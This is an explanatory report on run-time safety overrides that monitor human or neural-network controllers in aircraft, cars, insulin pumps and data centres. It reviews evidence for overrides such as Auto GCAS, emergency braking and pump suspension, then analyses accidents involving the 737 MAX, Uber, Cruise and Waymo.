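In May 2023, an F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off in South Korea. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), in less than 30 seconds it lost its inertial navigation and Auto GCAS, the override that protects disorientated pilots. The fault also disorientated the pilot, who could not see the horizon in the cloud and whose main and backup displays disagreed. He ejected safely at 710 feet.

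The F-16 in the Air Force's 2021 report crashed in Michigan in December 2020, killing its pilot, who had become disorientated at night. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS. Its pull-up warning used a radar altimeter on its belly, which could not measure height at such extreme angles, so no warning would have sounded. Auto GCAS uses a stored map instead, but it might not have worked either, because the aircraft's GPS was not tracking satellites and the pilot had been trying to realign the inertial navigation.

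Another F-16 pilot, from the Thunderbirds display team, died in April 2018. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that he blacked out after pulling more than 8.5 g in a half-loop towards the ground. He was unconscious for about five seconds and began to move the controls one second before impact. Any measure of how well the F-16 fleet is protected has to count deaths like this one, whether the override was missing, switched off or unable to help.

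Taiwan is also fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16Vs. Focus Taiwan reports that lawmakers have pressed for faster installation since an F-16V disappeared off the east coast in January 2026. The air force later said a computer failure could have caused the crash. If so, an override that depended on the same computer might have failed too.

Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, because its map contains only terrain. A system for both hazards passed flight tests in 2017. The Air Force Research Laboratory said a few years later that it still lacked a suitable encrypted data link for sharing aircraft positions.

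### From pilots to learned controllers

Auto GCAS checks whether the aircraft can still clear the ground, regardless of why it is diving. It needs no model of the pilot, so the same calculation would work if a neural network were flying. The F-16's service record applies less well to a network, because human pilots avoid the ground on almost every flight and the system is credited with about one save a year. A network that misjudged a certain kind of valley could trigger a pull-up every time it flew there, and the record includes little evidence about overrides that frequent.

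Returning control to a pilot also differs from returning it to a network. Altunkaya and Ozkol cite research that puts incapacitation after a blackout at 28 seconds, and Flynn puts the return of useful consciousness at 45 to 60 seconds. After that, the pilot no longer has the problem that caused the dive, but a network might make the same mistake again as soon as it regained control. The monitor could keep pulling the aircraft up, but the aircraft would never complete its task.

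Pilots can cancel an automatic pull-up. If a neural network flew the aircraft, designers could not let it cancel pull-ups without losing the safety guarantee, since a network that wrongly put the aircraft into a dive might also wrongly cancel the recovery. But without a pilot, nobody on board could cancel a pull-up triggered by a false alarm.

The reasons for delaying the override for a pilot would also not apply to a network. Aviation Today (2018) describes the system as acting only after a conscious, oriented pilot would have reacted. A pilot who has not pulled up by then may be unconscious or disorientated, and pilots can lose trust in an override that acts early. Designers could therefore use a larger margin for a network wherever the task allows it.

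The US Air Force is now flying F-16s with learned software that people remain responsible for overruling. According to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026), six modified aircraft in Florida carry autonomy software on top of their unchanged core avionics. A human pilot commands the take-off and can take control at any time.

### Emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. Many versions use a neural network to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. In those cars, the driver is the default controller, and the neural network is part of the monitor that can override the driver.

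Researchers can compare the millions of cars that have automatic emergency braking (AEB) with the millions that do not. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found that cars with both a collision warning and AEB ran into the vehicle ahead half as often as the same models without them. Their rate of such crashes with injuries was 56% lower.

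In 2025, PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, published a larger study. It found that AEB reduced these crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023. AEB that could detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%.

These studies have to allow for differences in how much, where and how carefully people drive. A common method compares crashes that AEB should prevent with crashes it should not affect, such as being hit from behind. Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times. If cars with AEB are also hit from behind 1,000 times but hit the vehicle ahead 480 times, the estimated reduction is 52%.

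The method fails if AEB changes the second kind of crash. Cicchino found that cars with a warning and AEB were hit from behind 20% more often, perhaps because they brake more suddenly than the drivers behind expect. If AEB caused that increase, the 1,000 crashes from behind in the example would have been 833 without it, and the true reduction would be about 42%.

False activations are harder to count, because most end without a crash or a police report. In 2022, the US regulator opened an investigation into 1.7 million Hondas after 278 drivers complained that their cars had braked for no apparent reason. Six of them reported a collision with minor injuries. The complaints, about one per 6,000 cars, do not give a false-alarm rate, because many drivers never complain and some who did may have missed a real hazard.

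A 2024 US rule requiring automatic emergency braking (AEB) includes two tests for false activation. The car must drive over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars without braking hard. These tests cover two known causes of false alarms but cannot measure how often false alarms occur on ordinary roads.

### Insulin pumps that stop delivery

Overrides in insulin pumps have the strongest evidence, because researchers can randomly assign patients to use them or not. A pump delivers insulin under the skin day and night, usually on a schedule that the patient and a doctor set. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood glucose, especially at night, when the patient may sleep through an alarm. The simplest override stops the pump for up to two hours when a glucose sensor reads below a set threshold and the patient does not respond.

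In 2013, Richard Bergenstal and colleagues tested an override that pauses insulin delivery in 247 people with type 1 diabetes. Over three months, patients with the override had 1.5 episodes of low glucose at night per week, compared with 2.2 without it. Their average glucose did not get worse, which suggests that the pauses did not leave them short of insulin overall. Four patients had a severe episode, all in the group without the override.

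An insulin pump that stops only once glucose is low acts late, because the insulin it has already delivered keeps working. Later pumps therefore predict glucose levels. One extends a straight line through the last few sensor readings, stops insulin if the line falls below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes, and restarts when glucose begins to rise. In 2018, Gregory Forlenza and colleagues had 103 people use it for three weeks and an ordinary sensor-equipped pump for another three. Participants spent 3.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL with the predictive pump, compared with 4.5% with the ordinary one.

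Neither trial involved a learned dosing program, but Boris Kovatchev and colleagues tested one in 2024. They trained a neural network to imitate an existing program that calculates doses from a model of the body. Fifteen adults used each program for 20 hours in a hotel. Their glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original program, and the network needed about a sixth of the computation. There were no serious adverse events.

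This is good evidence that the network had copied the program well under supervision. The trial did not compare the network with and without an override, so it does not measure what an override adds. Twenty hours is also too short to reveal rare dosing errors. A trial like those of the older pumps would have to run for months, with sensor and network failures recorded separately.

### Neural networks in cars and data centres

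The driving software sold with the Mercedes-Benz CLA from 2026 has two parts, a learned network and conventional software that can override it. It is among the clearest commercial examples of such an override. NVIDIA classes the system as Level 2, meaning that a person must supervise it throughout, so the network, the conventional software or the person may control the car.

NVIDIA's announcement does not explain how the car chooses between its learned and conventional driving software. Jensen Huang's remark about an evaluator that rates confidence does not specify whether the evaluator is learned, what threshold it uses or when it gives control back. The announcement also omits whether both sets of software depend on the same sensors and how often the conventional one takes over. It mentions the CLA's five-star Euro NCAP safety rating, to which the car's active safety features contributed,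 but that rating applies to the whole car and does not show how it switches between controllers.

In an earlier example, Google's AI company DeepMind used neural networks in 2016 to recommend cooling settings to operators of Google's data centres. By 2018, the networks were controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones that met the safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checked the settings against limits the operators had chosen. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the older rules would take over.

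DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30% after several months, which measures the benefit of the learned predictor. It did not report how often the local system rejected a setting or how many of those rejections were necessary. Mistakes are also easier to correct in cooling than in flying, because a large building warms slowly and switching back to the old rules can usually bring the temperature down in time.

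### What certification asks for

A new system has no service record, so its certification depends on evidence about its design. For aircraft, ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to limit the behaviour of complex functions with a run-time override. It lets developers use a Simplex-style design and put most of the verification work into the monitor, the switch and the fallback. The standard is voluntary, so an aviation authority still has to accept it for a particular aircraft.

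Slagel and colleagues show what a proof of this kind can require. In one of their examples, a delivery drone flies along a street towards another drone. The fallback moves it sideways until the two can pass safely, and the predictor gets control back once they have passed. If the drones must stay *D* apart, each flies at up to *V*, the fallback accelerates sideways at *A*, and the monitor checks every τ seconds, the fallback must take over before the gap shrinks to

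*D* + 2*V*(τ + √(2*D*/*A*)).

The square root is the time needed to move sideways by *D*, which is 2 seconds for *D* = 10 m, *V* = 15 m/s and *A* = 5 m/s². The fallback must take over at 73 m if checks run every tenth of a second, and at 100 m if they run every second. The proof therefore gives a sensor requirement that a certifier can test. It assumes nothing about the predictor except that its speed stays within the limit.

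International guidance for other machines is less specific. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, lists ways to reduce risk, including supervision by a conventional function that keeps a system within safe limits. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on existing car-safety standards. It calls for developers to argue, with evidence, that the AI meets its safety requirements.

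The European Union Aviation Safety Agency puts more weight on the learned component. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them, the agency asks developers for evidence about the training data, the learning process and how well people can understand the output. If developers then judge that too much risk remains, they add a further layer of protection, such as an independent monitor with a conventional backup. An override can therefore make up for gaps in the evidence about a network, but developers must still collect that evidence.

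## Accidents and breakdowns

An override can work as designed and still contribute to an accident if one of its designers' assumptions is false. The table lists six cases that official investigators or the companies involved have described. "Arbitration" means the rules that settle conflicts between commands, and "scope" means the range of situations the designers prepared for.

| Case | What failed | False assumption |
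|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Monitor, and limits on the fallback | A high sensor reading means a stall, and pilots will quickly correct any error |
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Monitor too slow, fallback disabled | The operator is watching the road |
| Cruise in San Francisco, 2023 | Choice of fallback | It is safe to pull over after this collision |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Arbitration | A car that seems to be in a bus's way should move |
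| Waymo in a blackout, 2025 | Capacity of the fallback | Requests for help come a few at a time |
| Waymo on closed freeways, 2026 | Scope | The car will recognise a closed lane and stay out of it |

On the 737 MAX, the default controllers were human pilots. In the other cases, the default controller was driving software that included neural networks.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when this angle was already high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. Every 737 has two sensors for the angle, one on each side, but Gates reports in *FAA cautions airlines on maintenance of sensors* that MCAS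 used only one of them on any given flight.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 21° too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. A single command could move the tail up to 2.5°, about half its nose-down travel. The captain could stop the movement with a switch on his control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch. He corrected the trim more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

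Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). All 157 people on board died. One faulty sensor reading had again triggered MCAS. The pilots switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, as Boeing's procedure required, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

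MCAS could not distinguish a stall from a broken sensor. It limited each command to 2.5° but did not limit their total. Each time the pilot released the switch, MCAS could begin a new full command, so the limit gave little protection.

Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with any malfunction. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds, but that the Lion Air crew took longer. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Summary* (2020). The committee found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were part of the reason it did not give MCAS the safety-critical classification that would have brought closer scrutiny during certification.

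### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). The car was then roughly 110 m from her and could have stopped in about 29 m by braking at 7 m/s².

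The software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object and lost the record of her earlier movement, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. It therefore never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so they added a one-second delay, called "action suppression", before any emergency manoeuvre. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise the software would sound a warning, slow the car gently and leave any further action to the operator.

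This rule treated a collision at 39 mph, the actual impact speed, as no worse than one at a much lower speed. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph 1.2 seconds before impact. If the brakes had acted at once and slowed the car at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 17 mph.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental software was driving. IEEE Spectrum reports that Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

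That left the operator as the only safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had increased the danger of such complacency by removing the second operator from its test cars.

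### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her at nearly 19 mph and stopped with her underneath.

The software then had two fallbacks. It was designed to keep the car still after a serious collision and to pull it out of traffic after a minor one, because a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash. It wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and began to pull over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, then stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. She survived with serious injuries.

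The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for a report that Cruise published in January 2024. A camera on the side of the car had the woman's legs in view until the car finally stopped. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The manoeuvre worked as designed, but the car selected it because of a perception error.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the roughly 5 million miles its cars had driven without a driver had a 5% to 39% chance of including such a crash, so even a company that examined every mile closely would probably have missed the problem.

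### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers lost electricity and that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. One passenger, Michele Riva, was a minute from home when his car stopped at a busy junction with no working lights. He tried customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked.

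Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the power cut. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe, and these requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

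Such a queue can grow quickly. Waymo has not published the real figures, but suppose five remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer ten a minute. If two requests normally arrive each minute, hardly any car has to wait. If a blackout raises this to 12 a minute, the queue grows by two cars a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the last of them will stand in the road for six minutes.

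A stopped car can also lengthen the queue by blocking other cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in images of the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have lengthened the delays, and that the cars may have rejected the advice they received. He labels both ideas as speculation.

Smith had already questioned whether waiting in a traffic lane should count as a safe fallback. Under the usual classification, a Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. He argues that a car that pauses in moving traffic, where a human driver would not, may belong in Level 3.

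During the blackout, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park.

### School buses and conflicting rules

In most American states, drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but set off again too early. Waymo explains why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

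The cars also had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This rule had caused no such trouble until Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its update, which reached 3,067 cars in November 2025, stopped the rule from overriding the wait for the bus.

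If an override uses a predictor's output as evidence, engineers need to recheck the override whenever they retrain the predictor. In this case, the rule stayed the same, but a new prediction method altered when it applied.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed, after more Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

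### Waymo on closed freeways

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. In its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo says that in the May incidents the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

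Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be inside one. It also made more remote assistance, which had run short in the blackout, available to cars that entered a zone. Freeway operations began to resume on 25 June.

The incidents resumed in the autumn, and Waymo recorded eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, it updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

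Another car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across a freeway to slow the traffic behind them. The Waymo went onto the shoulder before officers blocked it. Hogan remarks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that most drivers have never learned a rule for this situation and just stay behind the police.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, but it still tests cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). California will keep the restrictions until Waymo shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

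On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall for closed lanes and another for junctions where a person directs traffic. The second followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer who then passed briefly out of view. Waymo had fixed that problem by 6 November. It still had no lasting remedy for the closed-lane problem on 30 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and the cars are staying off freeways for now.

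None of these accounts reports a fault in the layer that checks Waymo's planned trajectories, or says whether that layer was meant to detect a closed lane. A check for collisions alone might have detected no problem, since a coned-off lane can be empty. The braking rule from the start of this report would have let the car enter the lane and braked only once a worker or a machine was within stopping distance.

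### Common-cause failure

Shared faults make voting between programs less reliable. This is an example of *common-cause failure*, in which a single event or flaw makes several parts fail at once. The San Francisco power cut put out the traffic lights and left many cars needing help from the same remote staff at once. A larger fleet would not have helped, because every car depended on those staff.

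Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flights. Two independent sensors would both fail once in 10 billion flights. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from something that affects both, such as ice, the sensors fail together once in 2 million flights, which is 5,000 times as often. Making each sensor less likely to fail on its own would then hardly reduce joint failures, because nearly all joint failures come from the shared cause.

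Ice caused a failure of this kind on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 in November 2014. The aircraft had three angle sensors, and two froze at nearly the same position as it climbed away from Bilbao. Its computers rejected the third sensor's correct reading because it disagreed with the other two, and the stall protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots regained control, and they had to switch off some of its air-data computers to disable the protection. The majority rule that contributed to this dive would have prevented the Lion Air accident, where only one sensor was wrong.

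### What accident reports leave out

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the evening before it crashed. Its crew, helped by a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, switched off the trim motor and flew on to Jakarta. But the aircraft's log contained no record of the continuous stall warning or the emergency procedure they had used. Indonesian investigators listed this omission among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. If the next flight had also landed safely, the investigators would probably never have examined either flight.

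Accident investigations begin after harm has occurred, so they reveal an override's failures more readily than its successes. If an override prevents 99 crashes and causes one, investigators will examine the one it caused and may never hear of the other 99. To find out whether the override does more good than harm, researchers need to compare crash rates with and without it, as they have for emergency braking in cars.

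Crash statistics leave out failures that do not cause a collision. Waymo's filings and recall documents describe at least 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones in 2026, and Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn cases. Those cases do not count against the company's record, which Sataua gives as 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says the software has changed since many of those miles were driven, so the average may not describe the cars now on the road.

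Investigators also depend on what companies disclose. Cruise did not mention in its first crash report to NHTSA that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Waymo describes what its cars did in its recall filings but leaves the field for the cause blank.

These systems also erred in different directions. Uber's car should have braked sooner, MCAS should have intervened less, Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, and Waymo's cars should have moved on at dark junctions. An investigator might recommend stronger overrides everywhere after studying only Tempe, or weaker ones after studying only the 737 MAX.

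In three of the cases, though, the designers relied on a person to make up for the machine's limits without establishing that the person would have enough time, attention or capacity. The pilots of Boeing's planes had a few seconds to diagnose a system most of them had never heard of. Uber's operator had to stay alert through long periods in which nothing happened. Waymo's remote staff had to answer many cars at once.

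### Remedies and their costs

**Independent sensors.** AVweb's *737 MAX* reports that the FAA required MCAS to use both angle sensors before the 737 MAX could fly again. MCAS now switches off if they disagree too much. This prevents a single bad sensor from triggering it, but the system cannot identify the faulty sensor from only two readings. If each sensor fails once in 100,000 flights, the aircraft loses MCAS about once in 50,000 flights. A third sensor could keep MCAS working, but it would add equipment and maintenance and would still be vulnerable to ice. European regulators therefore pressed Boeing to add an estimate of the angle calculated from other instruments. A different method is less likely to fail for the same reason, but engineers have to verify more software.

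After the crash, Uber made Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking available while its own software was driving. The NTSB judged that this reduced the risk. But two systems that can both brake the car will also produce more false alarms than one, and false alarms had led Uber to delay its own braking.

**Limits on authority.** The redesigned MCAS cannot issue repeated nose-down commands, and its total movement of the tail is capped, so pilots can overcome a mistaken command by pulling back on the control column. But a limited override may be too weak when it is needed. If engineers halved a car's emergency braking force to protect the vehicles behind it, the car would have to start braking earlier and would brake unnecessarily more often.

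A limit on an override also has to leave someone competent in control. In an airliner, that is the pilot. In a driverless car, limiting the override returns control to the network that the override is meant to correct, so engineers can do this safely only if the car has another fallback.

A fallback may need to depend on context, because no single response suits both a person under the car and a blocked junction. But Cruise's fallback already did, and the harm came from misjudging the context. Each added option requires another decision, which can be wrong in the same way as the predictor's.

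Comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes can help to set the rule. Suppose moving a car with a person underneath is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. After any impact with a person nearby, few sensors could justify that much confidence, so the car should stay still until someone has checked. In a blackout, with no collision and an ambulance waiting behind, a person is less likely to be underneath and blocking the lane does more harm, so the case for pulling over is stronger.

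After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with less hesitation when the traffic lights are out. This reduces the load on remote staff, but it also removes some human checks and makes safety depend more on the car's decisions. Waymo could instead employ enough remote staff to handle the worst hour of the year, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

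Keeping the cars off freeways is the only one of these remedies that does not rely on the software recognising a closed lane. It makes passengers' journeys slower, and the cars spend more of their time on city streets, among pedestrians and cyclists.
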